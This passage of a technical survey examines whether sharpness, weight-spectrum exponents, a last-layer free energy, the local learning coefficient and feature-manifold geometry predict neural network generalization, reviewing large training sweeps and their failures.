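Like rescaling, shifting a classifier's last-layer weights can leave its predictions unchanged. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and so do scores of 12, 11 and 10. Adding the same vector to the last-layer weights of every class changes all the scores by the same amount, so the predictions stay the same. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) shows that such a shift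 can alter a flatness measure that researchers use both in training and to certify robustness. Multiplying the measure by a correction factor almost never fixes this, so the paper instead takes the measure's lowest value over all possible shifts.

Even full invariance does not make a measure predictive, since a measure that returned 7 for every network would be fully invariant. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) treats invariance to rescaling as necessary but not sufficient. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats it as desirable but not necessary, partly because rescaling is only one of many ways to change a network's weights without changing the function it computes. Requiring invariance suits comparisons between models from different developers, where nobody controls the scale of the weights.

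The theory still does not rank networks, because a network with a smaller bound on its generalization gap can have a larger true gap. For example, one network could have a bound of 0.3 and a true gap of 0.05, and another a bound of 0.4 and a true gap of 0.01. Only tests on many trained networks can therefore establish whether flatter ones generalize better.

### The power-law exponent

The exponent α of a layer's weight spectrum describes how quickly large eigenvalues become rarer as their size increases. Each time the eigenvalue doubles, the density falls by a factor of 4 if α = 2 and by a factor of 16 if α = 4. A smaller exponent therefore means a heavier tail, with more very large eigenvalues.

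Before training, a layer's weights are random and its spectrum follows the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which has a definite upper edge. Training correlates the weights, and a tail of larger eigenvalues appears. *SETOL* (2025), which sets out a "semi-empirical" theory of deep learning, assumes that the parts of a layer responsible for generalization concentrate in this tail. Better models should then have a smaller tail exponent, α, at least when α is between 2 and 6. *SETOL* treats 2 as a critical value, below which further learning in the layer would be much harder. The theory draws its assumption about the tail and generalization from observed models and does not prove it.

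*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) also compares several possible causes of heavy tails. For example, a matrix whose entries are drawn independently from a heavy-tailed distribution has a heavy-tailed spectrum even though no learning has occurred. A small α therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned anything, let alone that what it learned will generalize to new data.

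### A free energy from the last layer

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, look for a statistical reason why weight spectra should indicate model quality. They divide a network into its features (the values that enter the last layer) and the last-layer weight matrix W. They ask how probable the training labels would be, on average, if the features stayed fixed and W were drawn from a normal prior. This average probability is the marginal likelihood, and its negative logarithm is the Bayes free energy. Low free energy means that the labels were relatively easy to predict from these features.

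Computing the free energy normally requires the features of every training example. Two assumptions remove that requirement. The first is interpolation: the network's outputs match the training targets exactly, so ΦW = Y, where Φ holds the features and Y the targets. The second is that W has the minimum norm, meaning that it is the smallest matrix that achieves this fit. Under these assumptions

WᵀW = Yᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁺Y,

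where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, a generalization of the ordinary matrix inverse. The right-hand side describes how well the features line up with the targets, and the left-hand side involves only the weights. For a network with m outputs, the free energy becomes

F = (r/2m) tr(WᵀW) − (1/2m) log det(WᵀW) + ½ log(2π/r),

plus terms that depend only on the dataset. Those terms cancel when the models being compared have the same training data, and only then. The number r is the regularizer, which sets how strongly the prior favours small weights.

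The best value of r is the one that minimizes F, and calculus gives r = m / tr(WᵀW). Substituting it leaves

F = ½(1 + log 2π) + ½ log(A/G),

where A is the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues of WᵀW and G is their geometric mean. For the eigenvalues (1, 1, 1, 1), both means are 1 and the last term is 0. For (3.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), A is again 1, but G is the fourth root of 0.0272, or about 0.41, and the last term is about 0.45. Multiplying W by 10 multiplies both means by 100, so the indicator does not change when someone rescales a whole layer. It can change if someone rescales hidden units by different factors, though the new last layer would then generally lack the minimum norm that the derivation assumes.

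In this example the uneven spectrum is the worse one, yet the theory of heavy tails associates large, isolated eigenvalues with good models. Wilson and colleagues address this by comparing only networks that already fit their training data. Random weights have a Marchenko–Pastur spectrum, which has the lowest free energy in the family of spectra they consider, but a network with random weights will not fit a complex dataset. In one experiment they trained an image network on randomly shuffled labels. The level of the free energy did not distinguish the untrained network from the trained one, and it followed the test loss closely only after the network had fitted the training set. The indicator is therefore meaningless for a model that has not learned its training data.

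### How well the free energy predicts accuracy

If the theory is right, models with lower free energy should be more accurate, so the two should correlate negatively. Wilson and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of −0.71 for a collection of public image networks, −0.66 for the Pythia family of language models on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and −0.77 for the Qwen3.5 family on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

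The figure for image networks leaves out two groups for which the indicator failed: networks that use dropout (randomly switching off units during training) just before the last layer, and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. For each group, the table gives the Spearman correlations of the free energy and α with accuracy, both of which should be negative.

| Image networks | Free energy | α |
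|---|---|---|
| Current versions, without dropout or vision transformers | −0.71 | 0.58 |
| Older versions of DenseNet, ResNet and VGG | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Dropout before the last layer | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Vision transformers | 0.14 | 0.77 |

In the older set, the failure came from VGG, which uses dropout. The free energy correlated at −0.80 within the DenseNet family and −0.90 within the ResNet family. Wilson and colleagues suggest that dropout prevents the last layer from forming the correlations that the indicator measures. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and a user would need to know a model's architecture and training recipe before trusting the indicator. The exponent α did worse, and other spectral measures were unstable. Four measures based on the size of the weights, some of them combined with α, correlated with accuracy at about −0.88 in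 the older set and between 0.35 and 0.54 in the current one.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Each family has only six models, and chance alone would produce a rank correlation of −0.66 or lower about 9% of the time and −0.77 or lower about 5% of the time. The models in each family also differ greatly in size, which may predict their accuracy just as well. The theory also does not strictly apply to language models. Wilson and colleagues note that large language models often do not reach zero training loss, so the interpolation assumption fails. Language models also usually have more outputs than last-layer features, so they need an alternative formula, which cannot directly compare models with different numbers of features. The derivation therefore does not explain the correlation, even if the correlation is real.

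### An optimal heaviness

Wilson and colleagues also worked out how the free energy depends on the shape of the spectrum. They describe the spectrum of a large layer by a distribution with two main parameters, κ and β, and call h = κ/β its heaviness. In the simplest case, with κ fixed and eigenvalues extending down to zero, the free energy is

F = rh/(4γ) − ½ log h + constant,

where γ is the ratio of the layer's width to its height. The first term rises with h and the second falls, so the free energy has a single minimum, at h = 2γ/r. With r = 1 and γ = 0.5, the optimum is h = 1. Leaving out the constant, F is 0.60 at h = 0.5, 0.50 at h = 1 and 0.65 at h = 2. A spectrum can therefore be too heavy as well as too light.

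This heaviness differs from the kind α measures. For a layer of given shape, h is proportional to the mean eigenvalue, so it largely reflects the overall size of the weights. When h is at its optimum, the free energy falls as κ increases. But with h held fixed, increasing κ narrows the spectrum and eventually returns it to the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, so the theorem does not support a general rule that heavier tails are better.

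In tests on ResNets, h fell during training, and test error was lowest when h reached its predicted optimum. The two would have agreed whatever the network had learned, because Wilson and colleagues set r from the size of the weights at the epoch (pass through the training data) with the lowest test error. Substituting this value into their formula for the optimum returns the h of that same epoch. When they set r from the weights at each epoch instead, the correlation with test error was very poor. They acknowledge that r needs tuning after the fact and that a way to derive it in advance would let developers stop training at the right time. In the Pythia models, by contrast, h stayed close to its optimum throughout training, κ rose as test loss fell, and both ways of choosing r worked.

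### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's extension of Bayesian statistics to models in which different weights can compute the same function. That redundancy undermined sharpness, and here it becomes the quantity of interest. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near a solution w* whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*, weighted by a prior. As ε shrinks,

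V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(k−1),

where c is a constant, k is a whole number and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so near-optimal weights are plentiful.

If the loss is a² + b², the weights with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, and λ = 1. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a²b². This loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the low-loss region surrounds both axes, and λ = ½. With ε = 0.0001 and both weights between −1 and 1, the disc has an area of about 0.0003 and the region around the axes about 0.22. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters and a single best setting, λ is d/2. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify weights whose loss is twice as close to the optimum.

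The coefficient also avoids the rescaling objection, because it keeps the same value under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, including rescaling. In the network with two weights, the loss depends only on the product w₁w₂. Near any perfect fit, one direction leaves the loss unchanged and the other raises it, so λ = ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) gives the result for a larger network with 10 inputs, 5 outputs and 4 hidden units that square their input. That network has 60 weights, but λ is typically 28 instead of 30, because each hidden unit can be rescaled in one direction without affecting the output.

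### Why it separates solutions of equal loss

In the Bayesian account, learning assigns a posterior probability to each region of weights after seeing n examples. The local free energy, minus the logarithm of a region's contribution to the marginal likelihood, is approximately

nL(w*) + λ log n,

where L(w*) is the average training loss at the best point in the region. If two solutions have the same loss, the first term cancels and λ decides between them. With n = 10,000 and coefficients of 20 and 22, the posterior favours the smaller one by roughly n², or 100 million to one, ignoring lower-order terms. A difference in loss can outweigh this, since an advantage of 0.002 per example would give the other solution odds of about 500 million to one. The coefficient is thus most useful where training loss cannot separate the candidates.

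Wang and Murfet studied such a case in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The networks learned to classify sequences of brackets, and two algorithms were perfect on the training data. One checks that the brackets nest correctly. The other checks only that there are equal numbers of each kind, so it accepts ")(", which the first rejects. Each algorithm has its own coefficient, which changes when the training data change.

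Cullen and colleagues examined grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but performs poorly on new data until much later, when it improves abruptly. In networks learning modular addition, they associate memorization with a higher coefficient than generalization. Estimates of the coefficient from training data alone tracked the start of generalization.

To estimate λ, researchers run gradient descent with added noise near w* and record the average rise in loss. The estimate is this rise multiplied by nβ, where β controls the amount of noise. With n = 10,000, β = 1/log n and an average rise of 0.02, the estimate is about 22. A penalty keeps the weights from straying too far, but it measures distance in the raw weights, so the estimate may depend somewhat on their scale even though the exact coefficient does not.

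### Gradient descent and the Bayesian account

Watanabe's theorem also gives the expected error on fresh data for a Bayesian prediction that averages over the whole posterior. This error is approximately λ/n if the model can represent the truth exactly and some technical conditions hold. Developers instead use a single set of weights found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights using small batches of examples. Levine calls it a central open question whether the same geometry predicts what gradient descent selects.

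The evidence so far is suggestive. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) states that there is little prior reason to expect SGD to prefer solutions with more redundancy, but shows that a noisy version of gradient descent is pulled towards them, more strongly the closer it gets. The result requires a kind of smooth loss function that ReLU networks do not have. Wang and Murfet, who rely on the correspondence in their experiments, describe it as a hypothesis with some theoretical and empirical support. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but its relation to the stages of SGD training remains conjectural.

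Grokking is a reason for caution because a network can stay for a long time at a memorizing solution even when another solution has higher posterior probability. Cullen and colleagues therefore use the coefficient to rank solutions and treat the timing of the switch as a matter of optimization.

A user who wants an indicator can partly avoid the question of selection by measuring λ at the weights that training actually found. The user then needs a reason to expect a network with a small λ to generalize well, however training reached it. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, note that the evidence for this had been empirical, and prove two partial results. The first is that the rank of the Hessian, which is the number of directions in which the loss curves at a minimum, is at most 2λ. In the two-weight network, both equal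 1. The second is that λ limits how many distinguishable models lie close to a perfect solution, a quantity that appears in standard bounds on the generalization gap. This limit does not grow explicitly with the number of weights, but it covers only differences between models that are larger than a fixed threshold, and it assumes that the model can represent the truth.

### Familiar data and average loss

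None of these arguments covers data that differ from the training data. The PAC-Bayes bound and the λ/n formula apply to fresh examples from the training distribution, and the last-layer free energy concerns the training labels. Levine gives the example of a program that learned to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to move right, and when someone moved the coin, it failed to seek it. Moving right and seeking the coin have the same loss on every training level and on every fresh level of the same kind. A preference for simple solutions might not help, because the shortcut may be simpler.

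There is a partial connection for attacks, because changing the input can have the same effect as changing the first-layer weights. Making an image 1% brighter is equivalent to increasing all of those weights by 1%, if the biases stay the same. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* proves a more general link between its version of flatness and smooth responses to the input. But a change in the weights applies to every image, whereas an attacker can choose a different change for each. Average loss can also hide a few very vulnerable inputs, such as the four recordings that separated Dikmen's two speech networks. Any claim that one of these indicators predicts failure under attack or in new conditions therefore needs separate evidence from models whose failures have been measured.

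## Training sweeps that test indicators against generalization

Since a valid bound can still rank two networks in the wrong order, researchers also test indicators on networks they train themselves. In a training sweep, they pick several settings, such as the learning rate and the number of layers, and a few values for each. They train a network for every combination, measure its indicators and generalization gap, and check whether each indicator ranks the networks in the same order as the gap does.

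An ordinary test set reveals the generalization gap, so the gap is not a hidden weakness. In the largest sweeps, every network fits its training data almost perfectly, which makes the gap nearly equal to the test error. The gap is still useful for testing indicators because most of the theory behind sharpness and similar measures concerns it, and researchers can easily measure it for thousands of networks. If an indicator fails to predict the gap, the theory gives little reason to trust it on failures that are harder to measure.

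### Why pooled results can mislead

Suppose a researcher trains three networks of each of three architectures, with these results:

| Architecture | Indicator | Generalization gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 6, 5, 4 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 10, 9, 8 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 14, 13, 12 |

Nine networks make 36 pairs. The network with the higher indicator has the larger gap in all 27 pairs with different architectures and the smaller gap in all nine pairs with the same architecture. Kendall's τ is therefore (27 − 9)/36 = 0.5 over all the networks but −1 within each architecture. A developer who has settled on architecture B and picks the network with the lowest indicator will get the largest gap of the three.

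This is Simpson's paradox, the reversal that Martin and Mahoney found when they separated the contest networks by depth. It happens here because the architecture affects both the indicator and the gap. A training recipe can also affect both, so *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports correlations separately for each recipe used to fine-tune an image model. Under mixup, which trains on blends of two images, sharpness correlated negatively with the gap, so sharper networks tended to generalize better.

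### Ten thousand convolutional networks

Jiang and colleagues ran the founding study of this kind. They trained convolutional networks, a standard type for images, to classify CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They varied seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, optimizer and weight decay, which is a penalty on large weights. Three values for each setting gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. With five repetitions and a second dataset, SVHN, which contains images of house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks in total.

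They stopped training each network when its training loss reached 0.01. Otherwise, some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted the generalization gap. They left out data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) because augmented networks generalize better but often cannot reach that loss. They also merged the normalization layers into the neighbouring weights before computing any indicator, in response to Dinh and colleagues' rescaling objection.

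The table gives τ for some of the indicators, both over all the networks and averaged within groups of networks that differ in only one setting. The within-group average guards against Simpson's paradox. In theory, τ should be positive for nearly all of these indicators, meaning a higher indicator goes with a larger gap.

| Indicator | All networks together | Average within one-setting groups |
|---|---|---|
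| Sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Sharpness bound, without that adjustment | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Remaining differences in training loss | 0.149 | 0.147 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Distance from the initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
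| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |

The best indicator was a form of sharpness. Jiang and colleagues searched for the largest change to the weights, in proportion to the size of each weight, that kept the training error at or below 10%. The smaller this change, the sharper the network. Within the groups, the indicator had an average τ of 0.516, which means that it put about 76% of pairs in the right order. For comparison, they also ranked the networks by their true generalization gaps after adding random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points. This ranking did slightly worse than sharpness within the groups, scoring 0.487, but much better over all the networks, scoring 0.714.

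The path norm and gradient noise both correlated with generalization in the expected direction for all seven settings. The path norm is the sum, over every path from input to output, of the product of the squared weights along that path. Rescaling the hidden units of a ReLU network does not change it. Gradient noise is how much the gradient varies between batches of training examples.

The spectral bound failed badly. It multiplies the largest singular value of each layer, which is the most that the layer can stretch an input. Among networks that differed only in depth, its τ was −0.908. The deeper networks had larger bounds, possibly because they contribute more factors to the product, but smaller generalization gaps. The distance from the initial weights also correlated negatively with the gap, although a larger distance increases the PAC-Bayes penalty.

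Jiang and colleagues also tested common rules of thumb, such as "more dropout means a smaller gap". Each rule applies to one setting, and the seven rules have an average τ of 0.588, higher than that of any indicator in the table. When only dropout changed, the dropout rule scored 0.969 and the best sharpness measure scored 0.148. Sharpness did better than the rules for width and choice of optimizer. So a developer who knows how each network was trained could often do as well without an indicator. Someone who downloads a network without knowing how it was trained could not apply the rules, and could compute sharpness only with the training data.

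### Failures that an average conceals

An average τ of 0.516 means that the indicator misranks 24% of pairs on average. It could be wrong about a quarter of the time in every comparison, or always wrong in one comparison out of ten and wrong about 16% of the time in the others. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a theory of generalization should be judged by its worst comparison rather than its average.

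Dziugaite and colleagues trained 10,000 networks in 1,000 configurations, with ten random seeds for each. The configurations differed in learning rate, depth, width, training-set size and dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN). Each comparison was between two configurations that differed in only one of these, such as two layer blocks against three. The sign-error is the share of seed pairs for which an indicator predicts the wrong direction of change in the generalization gap. The researchers gave more weight to pairs with clearly different gaps and discarded those where the difference could be noise from the test set.

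All 24 indicators had a sign-error of 100% in at least one comparison. The results depended on which setting changed:

- **Training-set size.** Most indicators correctly predicted that more data would reduce the gap. Some bounds based on the size of the weights instead rose with more data, mostly in shallow, narrow networks.
- **Width.** Every indicator had a worst-case sign-error close to 100%. Width had so little effect on the gap that only 328 of 4,000 comparisons remained after the noise filter.
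- **Depth.** On CIFAR-10, no indicator was much better than a coin flip on average. One PAC-Bayes measure did well when depth rose from three blocks to four but failed completely from four to five.
- **Learning rate.** Indicators based on the size of the weights did better than the others.

Some of these findings conflict with those of Jiang and colleagues, who found several good indicators for depth. In their sweep, the distance from the initial weights and the spectral bound also had τ values of about −0.7 when only the learning rate changed. The two studies used different ranges of settings, and most of Jiang and colleagues' networks used dropout, while none of Dziugaite and colleagues' did. The disagreement suggests that an indicator's record in one sweep may not hold in another, even for similar networks and the same two datasets.

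The worst case is a harsh standard for practical use, since one bad comparison among thousands is enough to fail an indicator. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore also looked for narrower conditions in which indicators were reliable. On SVHN alone, many had sign-errors near zero in 90% of comparisons, and the path norm was right in every comparison of depth. A PAC-Bayes bound made errors in only ten of the SVHN depth comparisons, all with very wide networks trained at low learning rates on 6,250 images. A developer who trains narrower networks on more data might reasonably accept those errors.

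### Small changes in training

Researchers in both sweeps checked only whether the indicator and the gap moved in the same direction. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, also examined the size of the change. They call an indicator fragile if a small change in training greatly alters its value or trend but barely affects the network's performance.

One of their tests used ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They trained on between 100 and 50,000 pictures and plotted the path norm against the number of pictures. With the usual form of SGD and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at around 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, another common optimizer, at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and no longer moved in one direction. Reducing Adam's learning rate to 0.001 brought it back to between 100,000 and a million, and it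 fell by a factor of about 10,000 as the training set grew. The test error was similar in all three cases.

The path norm could also keep changing after a network had fitted all its training data. Under SGD it slowly declined, but under Adam with a learning rate of 0.01 it rose from about 0.01 to 1. In another experiment, Zhang and Louis replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones. Changing Adam's learning rate by a factor of ten reversed whether the path norm rose or fell as the share of wrong labels increased.

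A PAC-Bayes measure that did fairly well in the earlier sweeps was much less sensitive to the optimizer, but it had another defect. Zhang and Louis computed it for ResNet-50 on MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, which are increasingly difficult. The networks' errors differed clearly across the datasets and fell fastest on MNIST as training data increased, but the measure had almost the same values on all three. This defect matters when comparing networks trained on different data, but a developer could still use the measure to choose between networks trained on the same data.

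Zhang and Louis had more success with a bound based on the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training data. It ranked the three datasets correctly and followed the fall in error as the training set grew. However, it depends only on the architecture and the data, so it gives the same value for any two trained networks that share both and can't be used to choose between them.

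Because the optimizer influences which solution training finds, Zhang and Louis accept that an indicator should respond to the optimizer when the network's predictions change, but not when they stay the same. Their clearest evidence is a mathematical result for networks with normalization layers. Training with a constant learning rate and weight decay produces exactly the same function at every step as a matched run with an exponentially growing learning rate, but the weights can be vastly larger in the second run. Any indicator that depends on the raw size of the weights will therefore change even though the predictions don't.

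The experiments with different optimizers are weaker evidence, because they hold only the test error roughly constant. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks with equal test error can behave differently on other inputs, and a useful indicator of hidden weaknesses must vary among such networks. Zhang and Louis propose an instability score that measures how much an indicator varies between networks with nearly the same test error, so a perfect detector of hidden weaknesses could score badly. Parameter counts have an instability close to zero, but in Jiang and colleagues' sweep they correlated with the generalization gap in the wrong direction. The score is most informative when the networks are also known to make the same predictions.

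### Sweeps with corrupted images

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, extended the design to a weakness that accuracy on the standard test set does not show. They trained three types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and tested them on two altered versions of its test images. CIFAR-10-C adds corruptions such as noise and blur, and CIFAR-10-P applies sequences of small perturbations. They wanted to predict how much lower a network's accuracy would be on the altered images than on the training images.

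Indicators that predicted the generalization gap on ordinary test images did not reliably predict it on altered images. Sharpness measures often still correlated with the gap in the expected direction, but some indicators with little relation to the ordinary gap were better at predicting the gap on altered images. Their success also varied by architecture. For calibration measures, the average τ on corrupted images was 0.355 for one type of network but only 0.092 and 0.044 for the other two.

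Nakai and colleagues then used each indicator to choose the network it rated best from each of 26 sets of candidates. Each set had one architecture, one sweep and one kind of altered image. The regret is 0 if the chosen network has the smallest gap in its set and 1 if it has the largest. The last column gives the share of sets in which the chosen network was among the best fifth.

| Basis for choosing | Average regret | 95% interval | In best fifth |
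|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.132 | 0.084–0.188 | 58% |
| Sensitivity to small changes in the input | 0.135 | 0.088–0.189 | 65% |
| Sharpness | 0.144 | 0.097–0.196 | 62% |
| Accuracy on held-out familiar images | 0.178 | 0.111–0.255 | 58% |
| Training loss | 0.195 | 0.122–0.275 | 50% |
| Calibration error | 0.206 | 0.138–0.283 | 42% |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360–0.426 | 20% |

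The leading indicators were clearly better than chance, but their advantage over ordinary accuracy was small. The intervals overlap considerably and don't account for some sets sharing the same networks. The best of many indicators will also tend to look better than it is, because its rank is partly due to luck. Nakai and colleagues call the ranking exploratory. A developer with held-out images could get most of the benefit from accuracy alone.

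The target also has a drawback, because a network that fits its training data badly can have a small gap. A network with 80% accuracy on the training images and 65% on the altered ones has a gap of 15 points, while one with 99% and 75% has a gap of 24, although the second is more accurate on both sets. The main comparison limits this problem by including only networks with a training loss of 0.01 or less, but Nakai and colleagues did not set that threshold in advance.

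The indicators' reliability here also depended on which training setting changed. For one architecture on corrupted images, many indicators were wrong about half the time or more when only the learning rate changed, but they did better when only the weight decay changed.

### Using an indicator for one kind of comparison

A sweep can show that an indicator and a failure change together as a developer varies a particular setting within the tested range, but not that they will do so in another architecture, in a much larger model or for a different failure. It also doesn't show that changing the indicator would change the failure. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. The length of its weight vector gives a bound on its error, but rescaling the vector doesn't change any of its predictions.

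An indicator can be useful without working everywhere. *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* (Jaegerman, Damouni et al., 2021) tested indicators computed from individual layers on two large public sets of trained image networks. In the first set, 32,768 networks shared a basic design and training recipe and differed only in the number of channels (parallel feature maps) in each layer. Several indicators reached a Spearman correlation of 0.9 or more with both test accuracy and the generalization gap. In the second set, 15,625 networks differed in the types of layer they used, and no correlation exceeded 0.5. The indicators could therefore help to tune the number of channels in an existing design, but would be a poor guide to choosing the design. Even the first result may partly reflect network size, since networks with more channels have more parameters.

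*Flatness After All?* (2025) also reports a strong association in a sweep of small networks. Its indicator, roughly the number of directions in which the training loss curves appreciably, had a τ of 0.84 with the generalization gap. The sweep varied the amount of training data, which has a large and predictable effect on the gap, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the indicator works for networks trained on the same amount.

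Ordinary sharpness was also an unreliable indicator of generalization in a language model. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes sweeps of GPT-2, an early transformer, on a collection of Wikipedia text, with different learning rates, batch sizes and weight decay. Under AdamW, a version of Adam widely used to train transformers, sharpness had a strong negative correlation with the gap in loss, so sharper models tended to have smaller gaps. A developer who applied the rule from Jiang and colleagues' image networks would have preferred the wrong models. Developers therefore need to check even the direction of an association in each new setting.

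In *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, Loftus (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits after replacing a fraction of the training labels with random ones. The fraction ranged from 0% to 100% across 21 levels, with three seeds at each. The indicator was the power-law exponent α of the weight spectrum in one middle layer, which had predicted accuracy best in earlier runs with six noise levels.

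Loftus fitted a straight line to 20 of the levels, used it to predict test accuracy at the remaining one, and repeated this for every level. The R² was 0.984, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The best measure based on the size of the weights had an R² of 0.149. Loftus suggests that a network trained on correct labels can concentrate what it learns in a few large eigenvalues, whereas memorizing random labels spreads the changes over many directions and makes the tail lighter.

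The same exponent was a weak predictor when the labels were clean and the settings varied. Across 180 combinations of width, depth, learning rate and weight decay, its R² was 0.167, slightly below the 0.219 for the overall size of the weights. This may be partly because the networks' test accuracies varied much less, from 91.1% to 98.6%, whereas random labels had reduced accuracy to about 10%. But Loftus found that the exponent was also a weak predictor on CIFAR-10, where accuracies varied more, from 62.7% to 78.8%.

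Loftus therefore recommends α as a way to detect bad training data, not as a general predictor of accuracy. This could be useful when the test labels may also be wrong, which would make measured accuracy unreliable. Loftus calibrated a detector on CIFAR-10 networks trained with known amounts of random label noise, then applied it to networks trained on labels from human annotators. The detector correctly estimated no noise for the clean labels. It was off by 3 percentage points when about 9% of the labels were wrong and by 9 points when about 40% were wrong. Loftus attributes the larger error to the calibration noise, which made every wrong label equally likely, whereas people mistake cats for dogs more often than for lorries.

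## Choosing among pretrained models by their features and weights

In the sweeps, researchers compared networks they had trained for the purpose. Most developers start from a network someone else has trained, and may have to choose between versions of it. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, offers two sets of weights for ResNet-50. The old set has an ImageNet accuracy of 76.130% and the new set 80.858%. A developer who wants to identify types of aircraft would normally download the new set.

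Choosing a pretrained model by its ImageNet accuracy assumes that a more accurate network also has better features for other tasks. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) found that ImageNet accuracy strongly predicted accuracy on 12 other datasets, but that the original training settings also had a large effect when the features stayed fixed. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) examined why a training objective that improves accuracy can make features less useful for other tasks. When this happens, the more accurate model has a hidden weakness. Chou and colleagues look for this weakness in a network's features, while Bae and colleagues use only the weights to look for models that lose accuracy on unfamiliar data.

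### The geometry of object manifolds

Chou and colleagues call the cloud of feature vectors from one class of pictures an object manifold. An image classifier's last layer separates the classes with flat boundaries, so the original task is easier when the clouds are compact and far apart.

To measure how separable the clouds are, Chou and colleagues consider random projections, which replace the features with a smaller number of random combinations of them. The critical dimension, N_crit, is the smallest number of combinations for which a flat boundary still separates the classes at least half the time. Well-separated classes survive a drastic projection, so their N_crit is low. It breaks down into three properties of the clouds:

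N_crit = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + R⁻²)),

where P is the number of classes, D the effective dimension, R the effective radius and Ψ the effective utility.

All three properties depend on anchor points, the points in each cloud that matter most for placing a boundary. The effective dimension D is roughly the number of independent directions in which a class's anchor points vary. The participation ratio also counts directions, but it treats every point in the cloud equally and ignores the other classes. The effective radius R is the size of the variation within a class relative to the strength of the class's average response. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) describes R as a noise-to-signal ratio.

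Utility, Ψ, lies between 0 and 1 and falls when a network compresses its clouds without making the classes easier to separate. Suppose P = 2, D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9. Then N_crit is 20/(0.9 × 2), or about 11.1. If training reduces D alone to 8, N_crit falls to 8.9 and the classes are easier to separate. But if Ψ also drops to 0.72, N_crit stays at 11.1, so the network has lost a fifth of its effective dimension without making the classes in the original task easier to separate.

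The formula is true by definition, because Chou and colleagues define D, R and Ψ so that they combine to give N_crit. It does not cover new classes, for which the argument is that a network can discard information a later user will need. A network trained only to tell cars from aircraft can ignore the difference between a saloon and a van. Training may pull all the cars towards a single point, which helps with the original task. But if every car had the same feature vector, no classifier using those features could tell one car from another.

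Chou and colleagues therefore treat low D and low Ψ together as a warning that the features are overspecialized. They connect this with shortcut learning, such as recognizing cows by the grass around them. They have not shown that compressed networks rely on shortcuts, and they leave the theory to future work. An untrained network has a very high effective dimension yet generalizes poorly, so the comparison is meaningful only between networks that have learned the original task about equally well.

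### A sweep with new classes

Chou and colleagues found this pattern in five types of convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They trained each type with all 96 combinations of four learning rates, four values of weight decay, three seeds and two optimizers. Every network had a training accuracy above 99%, and test accuracy ranged from 88% to 95%. They then froze the networks and trained linear probes on the features to classify CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 different classes.

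Networks with lower D and Ψ on CIFAR-10 tended to have less accurate probes on CIFAR-100. The association held for both optimizers, for different depths of ResNet, and with ImageNet in place of CIFAR-100. It was about as strong when Chou and colleagues measured D and Ψ on the training images, so a user would not need held-out data. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 correlated only weakly and inconsistently with probe accuracy.

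The simpler participation ratio also predicted probe accuracy well. The numerical rank, which counts the directions whose variance is at least a thousandth of the largest, worked in most cases but failed in a few, including VGG-19 trained with SGD. The main signal of poor transfer is therefore compressed features, and a user may not need the full theory to detect them.

Two features of the sweep weaken the result. Chou and colleagues describe the networks' accuracies as nearly identical, but they range from 88% to 95%, so the least accurate network has more than twice the error rate of the most accurate. The sweep also varied the learning rate and weight decay, either of which could affect both the geometry and the transfer.

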